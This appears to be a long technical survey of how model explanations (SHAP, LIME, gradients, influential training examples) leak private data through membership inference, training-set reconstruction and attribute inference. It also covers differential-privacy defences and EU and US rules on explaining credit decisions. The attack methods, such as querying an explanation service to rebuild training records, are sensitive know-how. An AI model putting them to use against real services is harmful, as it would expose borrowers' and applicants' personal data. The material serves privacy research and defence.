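An attack with lower overall accuracy can expose more people. Suppose an attacker tests 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. One attack identifies ten members with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else, so it is right 50.25 percent of the time. Another correctly classifies 60 percent of each group, but its confidence is the same for every person, so it doesn't prove whether any particular person is a member.

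Researchers now prefer to report the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. This is the share of members an attack finds when its threshold is set so that it wrongly flags only one non-member in 1,000. Random guessing scores 0.1 percent, the 60 percent attack scores 0.15 percent, and the attack that identifies ten people scores about 1.1 percent.

The two measures can differ greatly. When Ben Hmida and colleagues compared attacks on CIFAR-100, a Shokri-style attack that used Grad-CAM maps had a balanced accuracy of 77.5 percent but a true-positive rate of 0.6 percent.

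The chance that a flagged person is a member also depends on the share of candidates who are members. With a true-positive rate of 5 percent, about 98 percent of flags are correct if half the candidates are members, but only about a third are correct if one candidate in 100 is a member.

### Stronger attacks on feature attributions

*Please Tell Me More* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses explanations to infer whether an image was in a model's training set. The attack alters the pixels that the explanation ranks as most or least important and records how the model's confidence falls, because the pattern differs between training images (members) and other images. According to Oksuz and colleagues, the attack found 2.2 to 3.7 percent of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent on CIFAR-100, using seven explanation methods. But a version that divided the image into segments and altered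 them without an explanation also did much better than older attacks, so part of the success came from querying the model repeatedly.

Ben Hmida and colleagues report much higher rates for the same attack on CIFAR-100, between 15.7 and 16.5 percent. The difference is probably due to the "loss trajectory", the way the loss on a record changes during training. Their table describes the attack as including it, while the figures in the review are probably for the attack without it. The higher rates are also almost identical for all seven explanation methods. If the attack's success came mainly from the explanations, some methods would presumably help more than others.

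*Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (2024) applies likelihood-ratio tests to the variance and size of feature attributions. Such a test compares how likely the observed value is if the record was in the training data with how likely it is if the record was not. The paper reports that these attacks were considerably more successful than existing ones against fine-tuned image models. Judging each record by its own standard should help with photographs, where a single variance threshold had failed.

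In *DeepLeak*, from January 2026, Ben Hmida and colleagues tested 15 explanation methods with an attack that uses only the explanation. Their first version trained a shadow model in the usual way and found 0.07 to 0.52 percent of members on CIFAR-10 across seven of the methods. They then trained the attack with non-members from a different distribution, ran it with 20 random seeds and kept the best result. This raised the range for the same seven methods to 0.95 to 10.4 percent.

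The table compares true-positive rates at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, as Ben Hmida and colleagues report them.

| Explanation | CIFAR-100, Liu and colleagues | CIFAR-100, DeepLeak | Traffic signs, Liu and colleagues | Traffic signs, DeepLeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 16.3% | 6.8% | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| Integrated gradients | 16.0% | 16.4% | 1.7% | 43.5% |
| Grad-CAM | 15.8% | 6.8% | 1.9% | 0.7% |
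| SHAP | 15.7% | 11.8% | 1.3% | 28.8% |
| LIME | 16.3% | 10.5% | 1.3% | 21.5% |

There are three reasons to be cautious about the highest figures. The traffic-sign test had only 1,500 non-members, so a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent allows one or two mistakes, and a couple of unusual images could change the result substantially. Choosing the best of 20 seeds also favours the attack. Finally, the shadow model in the main experiments was trained on images from the real training set, so the attacker already had a fifth of it. When the attacker had only images from outside that set, the rates on CIFAR-10 were between 0.9 and 9.0 percent, which is still far above guessing.

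Overfitting seems to matter less for this attack than for earlier ones. When Ben Hmida and colleagues improved the CIFAR-100 model's accuracy on new images from 45 to 80 percent, the rate for Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, fell from 18.0 to 6.1 percent, but the rates for the other six methods changed by at most slightly more than one percentage point. The researchers didn't compare the attack with one that uses only the model's probabilities, so it is unknown how much the explanations leak beyond what those probabilities already reveal.

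### One LIME explanation per person

Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues (2026), in *XposedMIA*, made LIME explanations useful to an attacker. They consider a service that returns a label and the weights e and intercept b of LIME's linear formula, but no probabilities. The attacker uses the formula to estimate how far the record x lies from the point where the decision would change:

distance = |e·x + b − 0.5| / ‖e‖

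Suppose LIME's formula for an applicant is 0.1 + 0.4u + 0.3d. With u = 0.5 and d = 1, it gives 0.6, which is 0.1 above the decision threshold of 0.5. The weight vector (0.4, 0.3) has length 0.5, so the applicant's distance from the decision boundary is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Training tends to move the boundary away from training records, so a long distance usually suggests that the record was in the training set. This relationship can reverse, so the attacker checks it on records whose membership is already known.

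Shokri and colleagues had used only the variance of LIME's weights. The new formula also uses the intercept b, and e·x + b is LIME's estimate of the model's probability. A service that hides its probabilities but returns the whole LIME formula therefore reveals approximate values for them.

The table shows how often several attacks were right, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. The simplest attack assumes that a record was in the training data if the model labels it correctly. An earlier attack by Choquette-Choo and colleagues measures how much a record can be altered before the model's label for it changes. The attack in the last row uses counterfactual explanations, which show a person an altered record that would get a different decision.

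| Attack | Queries per record | Purchase | Location | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label means member | 1 | 69.2% | 66.1% | 65.2% |
| Choquette-Choo and colleagues, labels only | 10,000 | 87.4% | 89.2% | 80.3% |
| LIME distance | 1 | 85.0% | 71.0% | 64.0% |
| Counterfactual distance | 1 | 95.0% | 80.2% | 82.0% |

On Texas, the LIME attack did slightly worse than checking whether the label was correct. On Purchase, it did almost as well as an attack that used no explanation but needed 10,000 queries per record. Much of the benefit of an explanation to the attacker here is that fewer queries are needed, as in model extraction. Limiting queries is therefore unlikely to stop an attacker who needs only one per person.

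The attacker must also know beforehand whether some records were in the training data. Hamdache and colleagues suggest that about 30 are enough, although the main results used 270 to 300 known members and as many non-members. On the Adult data, the counterfactual attacks did no better than guessing. The paper reports only average measures, so it doesn't show how many people an attacker could identify with near certainty.

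### Influential examples reveal themselves

Feature attributions indirectly reveal whether someone's record was in the training data, but a service that explains a decision by showing influential training examples reveals the records themselves. A person's record is often influential for the prediction about that person, so an attacker can submit the record and check whether the service returns it. If it does, the person was certainly in the training data.

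Shokri and colleagues tested this with logistic regression models trained on about 2,000 records each. They measured each record's influence exactly by retraining the model without it. The photographs in the table show dogs and fish, which the model had to tell apart.

| Records shown per explanation | Hospital | Photographs | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 16% | 10% |
| 5 | 63% | 24% | 21% |
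| 10 | 75% | 28% | 28% |

When each explanation showed five records, 63 percent of the Hospital training records appeared in their own explanations. For children under 10, the figure was 100 percent. These children made up 0.2 percent of the data, or about four records in each training set, so that figure is based on few children, even over ten repetitions. Bird photographs, which were also rare, appeared in their own explanations 84 percent of the time.

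The earlier example with the training data 1, 2, 3 and 10 shows why unusual records are more exposed. The training examples' gradients are 3, 2, 1 and −6, so the 10 has the most influence on any query, ignoring signs. Someone who submits either the 2 or the 10 therefore gets the 10 back.

Belonging to a small group doesn't always increase the risk, which is greatest for people whose records the model can't easily predict from anyone else's. In the Adult data, only 1 percent of records of people under 20 revealed themselves. The model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000, and almost nobody that young does, so each of these records is easy to predict from the others. The share was also below the 21 percent average for Black people (16 percent), but above it for Asian and Pacific Islander people (40 percent).

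Even if a bank never showed a person's own record in that person's explanation, an attacker could still use published influence scores to infer who was in the training data. Shokri and colleagues found that, among records that did not appear in their own explanations, the highest influence scores had a different distribution for members and non-members of the training set.

### Rebuilding a training set

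Reconstruction is harder because the attacker starts without records. Random queries soon keep returning the same few influential examples. After 1,000 random queries that each returned ten examples, an attacker had recovered less than 2 percent of the photographs and about 3 percent of the Hospital records.

Shokri and colleagues designed an attack that avoids the records it has already found. Suppose the full model's log odds for a query y are w·y + b, and the model trained without record x gives w′·y + b′. The record has no influence on any query for which the two models agree:

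(w − w′)·y + (b − b′) = 0

The service returns influence scores with the examples, so the attacker can calculate w′ and b′ from enough queries near the point that revealed x. The attacker then chooses queries that satisfy the equation, which removes x from the explanations and lets another record appear.

Each recovered record adds one equation that later queries must satisfy. With two features, the first record restricts those queries to a line, and the second restricts them to a single point. The attack is therefore guaranteed to recover only about as many records as there are features.

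| Training set | Features | Training records | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 2,048 | 1,800 | 1,790 (99.4%) |
| Adult | 104 | 2,000 | 92 (4.6%) |
| Hospital | 127 | 2,000 | 81 (4.0%) |

Each photograph's features were 2,048 numbers computed by a public image network. Recovering one photograph took about 2,048 queries, or more than 3.5 million for the whole set. The attack would be harder against a service that accepted only real photographs. The result still shows that using many features can expose almost an entire training set.

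For the two tabular datasets, a simpler method can recover more. The attacker submits each recovered record as a new query, collects the records given as its explanation, and repeats. Starting from a random record, this usually recovered slightly more than the largest group of records that can all be reached from one another in this way. That group had 228 records for Hospital and 167 for Adult, or about 11 and 8 percent of the training data. Most of the other Adult records never appeared in the explanation for any training record, so this method could not find them.

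These experiments used small datasets and simple models. As the training set grew, the share of records revealed by their own explanations fell slowly, but the number of such records rose.

### When an explanation reveals the application

An explanation can also expose someone who was never in the training data. Suppose the average credit use is 0.30 and the refused applicant's report gives credit use a SHAP value of 0.69. Anyone who knows the average and the small credit model's weight of 3 on credit use can calculate that the applicant uses 53 percent of their credit (0.30 + 0.69/3 = 0.53).

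According to Oksuz and colleagues, Luo, Jiang and Xiao (2022) showed that similar attacks work on more complicated models. The attacker submits made-up records to the service to learn how SHAP values depend on the features, then uses another person's shared or stolen report to estimate that person's features. Luo, Jiang and Xiao tested the attack with explanation tools from Google, Microsoft and IBM. It generally worked best on neural networks and on the features that mattered most to the model.

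The small credit model shows why important features are easier to recover. If the bank rounds SHAP values to one decimal place, an attacker can still recover the value of a feature with a weight of 3 to within about 0.017. If the weight is 0.05, the attacker can recover the value only to within 1, which could be too imprecise to reveal anything about it.

An attacker can also infer sensitive attributes without recovering a whole record. Duddu and Boutet, whose work Oksuz and colleagues also review, inferred attributes such as race and sex from explanations. Their attacks worked even when the model had never received the attribute, because other features correlated with it. Explanations alone gave better results than predictions alone, and combining the two didn't consistently help. An attacker may therefore still be able to infer race from a credit model's explanations after race has been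 removed from the model.

Explanations of image predictions can also expose personal data. Zhao and colleagues reconstructed input images better from predictions and saliency maps together than from predictions alone. A saliency map keeps each score at its position in the image, so it can show part of the layout of a face or scan.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can change what a system releases. If the datasets D and D′ differ in one record, then for any set S of possible outputs

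Pr(output in S, given D) ≤ e^ε × Pr(output in S, given D′) + δ

Small values of ε and δ mean strong protection. If S contains the outputs that would make an attacker answer "member", the formula limits membership inference directly:

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent and a negligible δ, the true-positive rate can be at most about 0.27 percent when ε is 1, and about 5.5 percent when ε is 4. When ε is 8, the limit is above 100 percent, so the formula provides no guarantee at that false-positive rate. Real attacks may have much lower true-positive rates than these limits.

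A developer can train the model with differential privacy, usually by limiting each example's gradient and adding noise at every training step. Patel, Shokri and Zick (2022) point out that an explanation computed only from such a model adds no further risk to the training data. If an explanation method also uses private reference data, that data needs separate protection, so they developed differentially private explanations. Their algorithm tries to use as little of the privacy allowance, measured by ε, as possible. The risks from separate releases can add up, so a hundred explanations with an ε of 0.1 each have a combined ε of up to 10.

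Private training lowers accuracy. In Ben Hmida and colleagues' experiments, training with ε between 8 and 10 reduced the models' performance by 2.5 to 10 percent. According to Oksuz and colleagues, Liu and colleagues also found that private training reduced membership inference but could substantially damage both the predictions and the explanations.

Private training doesn't protect a new applicant's query, since the applicant's record was not in the training data. It also doesn't protect examples that a method selects from the raw data after training.

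Differential privacy sets a stricter limit on showing influential examples. Suppose a service shows a past borrower's record with probability q. If the bank deletes that record, and no copy exists, the service can never show it. Differential privacy then requires q ≤ e^ε × 0 + δ = δ. With a typical δ of 0.00001, the service could show the record with a probability of at most 1 in 100,000. A differentially private influence method therefore cannot routinely display real training records. It could release noisy totals for large groups, such as how much all loans from one year contributed to a decision, but these totals would not help a developer find one mislabelled record.

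This conflict is sharper for rare records, because they often have the most influence and need the most protection. Shokri and colleagues warn that minorities may have to accept either greater exposure or poorer explanations.

### Clipping, masking and noise

Ben Hmida and colleagues tried to reduce leakage without retraining the model. For methods with no settings to adjust, such as the plain gradient, they limited extreme scores (clipping), set weak scores to zero (masking) and added random noise. For methods with settings, such as SHAP and LIME, they searched for settings that leaked less. They report that these changes reduced membership leakage by 46.5 to 95 percent and usefulness by an average of 3.3 percent.

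The table compares this approach with private training. The figures are true-positive rates at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. ProtoDash explains a prediction by choosing representative examples from a dataset.

| Explanation and data | No defence | Adjusted explanation | Private training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, CIFAR-100 | 18.8% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| SmoothGrad, CIFAR-10 | 10.4% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
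| Integrated gradients, traffic signs | 43.5% | 15.9% | 0.4% |
| SHAP, traffic signs | 28.8% | 0.3% | 8.2% |
| LIME, traffic signs | 21.5% | 0.1% | 18.5% |
| ProtoDash, CIFAR-10 | 14.9% | 0.0% | 13.8% |

Adjusting the explanation seems to work well for most methods, but integrated gradients still leaked a lot on traffic signs. The high rates for SHAP and LIME after private training are surprising. The privacy guarantee was so weak that they could reflect real leakage, but the attack might also be detecting some difference between the two sets of images other than membership.

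The small loss of usefulness is less convincing, because Ben Hmida and colleagues measured usefulness by stability, or how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. An explanation that gives every feature the same score for every applicant would be perfectly stable but useless. The researchers had also considered infidelity, which measures how well an explanation predicts the model's behaviour, but rejected it because its values varied too much between methods.

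For the plain gradient on traffic signs, adding noise alone counted as an 88 percent improvement in stability, although noise contains no information about the model. For SHAP and LIME, one way to reduce leakage is to divide an image into fewer, larger segments, but this also makes the explanation coarser. A better test would be whether the adjusted scores still predict how the model's output changes when someone changes the input.

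These defences also have no mathematical guarantee, so a stronger attack could defeat them. If the service adds fresh noise to each explanation, an attacker can request the same one 100 times and average the results, which reduces the noise tenfold. Returning the same noisy explanation whenever someone repeats a query would prevent this, though an attacker might still be able to average the results of slightly different queries.

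Choosing an explanation method that has resisted attacks so far is not a reliable defence either. LIME and SmoothGrad looked safe in Shokri and colleagues' tests, but later attacks extracted membership information from both. Reducing overfitting has few drawbacks and usually helps, but it does not guarantee protection.

Protecting only the predictions is not enough. MemGuard defends against membership attacks by altering a model's confidence scores, but it leaves the explanations unprotected. Oksuz and colleagues report that Liu and colleagues' attack still worked well against it, with an area under the curve of 0.872 to 0.885, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

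### Withholding or replacing real records

The simplest way to protect past borrowers is to keep influential examples inside the bank, where a developer can use them to find errors. The applicant then cannot see which cases shaped the decision, and staff access is still a risk. Oksuz and colleagues describe a membership attack by Cohen and colleagues that needs such access and uses self-influence, the effect of a training record on the model's prediction for that record.

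The bank could instead show invented records, or records of people who have agreed to their use. These can illustrate what a typical accepted or refused applicant looks like. But a replacement didn't influence the model as the real record did, so the explanation no longer accurately shows which training records influenced the prediction. A replacement that closely copies a rare record could also expose the person it was meant to protect.

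For reports about applicants, the important controls are on storage and sharing. Oksuz and colleagues recommend treating explanation reports as sensitive data, with restricted access, encryption and limits on how long the service keeps them. These measures leave the explanation unchanged, but they cannot help once an applicant posts the report online. The bank can reduce that risk by giving applicants the main reasons in words, without the exact scores, which an applicant may not need but an auditor might.

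## Deployed systems and law: what is disclosed, and to whom

A bank that rents an attribution tool from a cloud provider gets an exact score for every feature, but an applicant it refuses usually gets only a few phrases explaining the decision. This difference is partly due to commercial habit and partly due to law.

### Scores for the bank, reasons for the applicant

By 2025, Google's Vertex Explainable AI offered sampled Shapley values, integrated gradients and XRAI, an image method that builds on integrated gradients. Amazon's SageMaker Clarify used a version of Kernel SHAP. Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning explained a simpler model fitted to imitate the real one, so its explanations could be wrong where the two differed. Google's service could also return the training examples whose representations in the network were most similar to the input's, but these were not necessarily the most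 influential examples, as with the bird photographs in the user study.

The company that runs the model sees the output of these tools and decides what to pass on. In US credit scoring, it usually passes on reason codes, which are standard phrases such as "proportion of balances to credit limits is too high". A score normally comes with up to four codes, plus one about recent credit inquiries if they affected the score. A traditional scorecard assigns points to each range of each factor, and the codes list the factors on which the applicant lost the most points relative to a reference. The official commentary on Regulation B accepts at least two references: the average for applicants who scored at or just above the cutoff, and the average for all applicants.

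Reason codes reveal very little. A lender with 40 possible codes can produce about 2.2 million ordered lists of four, so one list carries at most about 21 bits of information, less than a single SHAP value stored as a 32-bit number can carry.

Outsiders can't apply influence methods to hosted language models, which mostly return text. In 2025, OpenAI's interface could also return the log probabilities of up to 20 candidates for each token that some of its models generated, while Anthropic's returned none. Probabilities for newly generated tokens aren't enough for a method like ContextCite, which needs the probability of the same response after each deletion from the prompt. An outsider can still delete passages, generate the answer many times and count how often it changes, but this takes far more queries.

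### OLMoTrace and word-for-word matches

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute, publishes the training data of its OLMo language models. In April 2025 it launched OLMoTrace, which shows users where parts of a model's answer appear word for word in that data. It works in four steps:

1. At each position in the answer, find the longest run of tokens that also appears in the training data.
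2. Discard runs that lie inside longer ones, and keep those made of the rarest tokens.
3. Retrieve up to ten training documents for each remaining run.
4. Rank the documents with BM25, the keyword formula, by their similarity to the whole conversation.

The search takes seconds because the institute has sorted every position in the training text alphabetically by the words that follow it. Each step of the search can then rule out half of the remaining positions, so finding a phrase among four trillion positions takes about 42 steps.

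An OLMoTrace match is proof that the text was in the training data, and so is stronger evidence than any membership inference attack on the model's outputs. But like any keyword search, OLMoTrace doesn't use the model's parameters, so a match doesn't show that the text influenced the answer. If a thousand documents contain the phrase, removing the one displayed would probably change nothing. The model could also have produced a common phrase without being trained on that document. And the search misses influential documents that share no wording with the answer, such as the English texts that affected Korean answers in Grosse and colleagues' largest model.

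The tool is still useful for checking whether a model has copied a passage, or for seeing what its training data contained on a subject. It adds little privacy risk because the documents are already public, whereas a bank couldn't offer the same service for its loan records without exposing private information.

### Paying by attribution

Some companies have proposed paying rights holders based on how much their work contributed to an output. ProRata, which runs an AI answer service, promised publishers half of its revenue, shared according to how much their articles contributed to each answer. It credits articles retrieved while answering, so it attributes answers to the model's context, not its training data.

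Some companies claim to trace outputs to training data. Bria, an image-generation company that trains on licensed pictures, says it pays contributors according to how much their images influence what customers generate. In September 2025 the Swedish music society Stim launched a licence for AI companies that relies on attribution software from Sureel. Both methods are proprietary, and "influence" in a payment scheme may mean only that an output resembles a training example. Only retraining the model without a given work could show whether payments match that work's leave-one-out effect.

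Even an accurate method would be an awkward basis for royalties. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, changing the random seed made the ranking of individual training blocks almost unrecognisable, so a songwriter's income could depend on the random order in which the songs were used in training. Two near-identical recordings could each have a leave-one-out effect of zero. Dividing money among large catalogues should be more stable than dividing it among songs. Paying by the amount of material supplied is even cruder, but both sides can check the amount.

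### The ten-euro phone contract

The leading European case on explaining automated decisions began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The agency claimed its method was a trade secret. It told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it supplied suggested, contrary to its assessment, that she was creditworthy.

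An expert for the Vienna court thought CK should receive the data about her that the agency had used, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor, and the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value. So that she could check this information, the expert also wanted her to have a list of scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. A competitor who obtained these documents would have had most of the scorecard.

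The Court of Justice of the European Union's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, gives authorities access to more information than it gives the person affected by a decision. The Court held on 27 February 2025 that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a genuine right to an explanation of decisions based solely on automated processing. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step doesn't meet this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

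A feature attribution may not contain the information needed to follow that suggestion. Shapley values, for example, don't show whether fixing one problem would help. A list of SHAP values would help show which data affected the result, but the company should explain the list in words and add a few changes to the data that it has tested by running the model. An influential training example would not be suitable, because it doesn't explain how the company used CK's data and it is somebody else's record.

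The tested changes also reduce privacy. These counterfactual explanations told Hamdache and colleagues' attackers more than LIME did about whether a record was in the training data. Telling an applicant "with less than 40 percent of your credit in use, we would have accepted you" reveals less than a full altered record, but it still reveals one point on the model's decision boundary.

If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or court. That body then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court ruled that EU law doesn't allow such a blanket exclusion.

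### Article 86 and its uncertain start

The EU's AI Act adds a second right to an explanation. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* lets a person ask whoever used a high-risk AI system for a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026).

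Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so Article 86 should matter most when a loan officer decides with the help of a model. SHAP values could then supply some of the main elements of the decision, but they wouldn't explain the model's role. The applicant would also need to know whether the officer could overrule the score and whether the officer had relied on anything else.

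It is harder to say when the right in Article 86 begins. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as credit models. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that provisions without a new date apply from 2 August 2026.

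Article 86, as worded, therefore already applies. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections, so a bank could argue that none of its systems is high-risk yet. That argument seems plausible, so an applicant who wants an explanation before December 2027 would be safer relying on the GDPR where it applies.

The amended Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the new start date only if the systems' designs later change significantly, so a bank that keeps its 2026 credit model unchanged may never owe an explanation under Article 86. Many banks retrain their models regularly, and the amended article doesn't specify whether new parameters in the same design count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

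### The public summary of training content

A separate rule in the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content. In the European Commission's July 2025 template, providers list the main datasets, the kinds of licensed and user data, and the internet domains that supplied the most scraped text. For most providers, this means the top 10 percent of domains.

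The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The 2026 amendments did not change these dates.

A newspaper can use the summary to learn that a developer scraped its website, but not whether the model saw a particular article or whether that article affected an answer. Developers therefore don't need training-data attribution to write the summary, and feature attribution is irrelevant to it. A list of influential examples for one answer wouldn't be an adequate summary, because the examples might come from a tiny part of the data.

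### Refusal letters in the United States

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B require lenders to state the reasons for refusing credit. The reasons must be specific and principal, and must accurately describe the factors the lender "actually considered or scored", according to the standard quoted in the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023).

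Feature attribution suits this duty well, because a lender can rank the factors and turn the top few into sentences. However, conditional SHAP values can credit a feature the model never uses, and a notice naming that feature would misdescribe what the lender scored. Filling in left-out features independently of the others is safer here. Citing an influential past borrower's record wouldn't satisfy the rule, because it doesn't identify any factor in the applicant's own file.

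The federal regulator's position has changed more than the rule has. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) said in *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) that lenders must give specific reasons even when a complex algorithm prevents them from identifying those reasons accurately. In a second circular, in 2023, it warned lenders that the checklist in the official sample forms often wouldn't be enough. According to Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, the CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, and has dismissed most of its enforcement actions.

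Withdrawing a circular doesn't repeal the law it interpreted. The CFPB did amend Regulation B in April 2026, effective 21 July, but none of the three changes described in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concerns the reasons in a refusal notice. They cover claims of indirect discrimination, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programmes.

*CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), a trade column by the head of a risk-management company, reports a further change, a "Circular 2026-03" that restated the duty on 5 May 2026. The report is unconfirmed, and Liput may have confused this circular with the withdrawn Circular 2022-03, which the description closely resembles. Lenders have to give specific reasons in either case.

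| Duty | Status in December 2026 | Would a feature attribution satisfy it? | Would an influential example? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR explanation of automated decisions | in force | partly; needs plain words and probably tested changes | no |
| AI Act, Article 86 | disputable until December 2027 | partly; must also explain the system's role | no |
| AI Act, training summary | in force for new models; August 2027 for older ones | no | no |
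| US refusal notice | in force; CFPB guidance withdrawn | yes, if it is faithful and the lender turns it into specific reasons | no |

None of the four duties entitles anyone to see the training examples behind a decision. A past borrower can ask a European bank what data it holds about them, but that data does not show how their record affected other people's loans.

### Three levels of access

The applicant needs a short answer that gives the main reasons in words, the values the bank used, and one or two changes that would have led to acceptance. The values matter because the bank may have recorded one wrongly. The Court of Justice of the European Union treats checking one's data as part of a separate right of access, so a bank can't use the complexity of its model as a reason to refuse.

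A court, regulator or auditor needs more than attributions, because a developer can train a model to produce misleading ones. They need to run the model themselves, so that they can vary the applicant's data and see whether the stated reasons hold. They also need to know the baseline and how the bank filled in absent features. If the complaint concerns the training data, they need that too.

European law provides some ways to disclose information to a limited audience. Data-protection authorities can demand all the information they need, and their staff have a duty of professional secrecy. In lawsuits over stolen trade secrets, courts can restrict access to documents and hearings to a small group, which must include at least one person from each side and their lawyers. Under the European Union's 2026 amendments, bodies that protect fundamental rights can get documentation about an AI system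 through the market surveillance authority, which must request it from the company where necessary.

Under the same amendments, when a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must give that company technical documentation, information about known limitations and targeted access for testing, unless the provider had clearly ruled out such a use. Without this information and access, a lender that builds on another firm's model could be unable to explain its own decisions.

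The developer can reasonably see everything, including influence scores and the training records they point to. Most employees don't need the records, though, and the bank can log who looks at them.

This arrangement depends on the middle level working, and CK's case isn't encouraging. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that the agency had failed to explain her score. The enforcing authority then decided that the agency had done enough, although it had told her nothing new. More than five years after the Austrian court's ruling, the Court of Justice clarified what the explanation must contain and sent the case back to Vienna, and few people would pursue a dispute over a €10 phone contract that far.

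### How much should be public?

Supporters of wider disclosure can cite the CFPB as an example of why evidence that only a regulator can see is of little use once the regulator stops looking. Thousands of explanations together might also show that a lender treats one group worse than another, which a single refusal letter can't. Consumer organisations could use such evidence in collective actions under the AI Act, which A&O Shearman reports they have been able to bring since 27 July 2026.

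Withholding explanations also protects less than companies tend to suggest. Magara and colleagues copied credit-style models without using any explanations, so a bank that withholds its reasons but answers unlimited queries can still leave its model, which is more valuable, open to copying.

The usual objection to disclosing the features a credit model uses is that applicants would game the system. How much harm this does depends on the feature. If applicants pay off debt because the bank told them to, they become more likely to repay, which also benefits the bank. If the model relies on the time of day when people apply, applicants can change that without becoming any more likely to repay. Publishing such a feature would ruin it as a predictor, but a lender that fears this has also learned that its model relies on a fragile signal.

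Secrecy is much easier to justify when it protects people than when it protects methods. Past borrowers didn't agree to have their records disclosed in another person's refusal letter, and exact attributions can expose information about the applicant too. A bank can publish the main factors and typical reasons behind its lending decisions without creating either risk.

The model itself is difficult to protect because the queries that let an outsider audit it also let them copy it. The earlier check on a single refused applicant took 300 queries, three times as many as AUTOLYCUS needed to copy a logistic regression model closely. A query limit low enough to prevent some copying would therefore also prevent a careful audit. Registering researchers and binding them by contract would work better, as long as the company being audited doesn't choose them.
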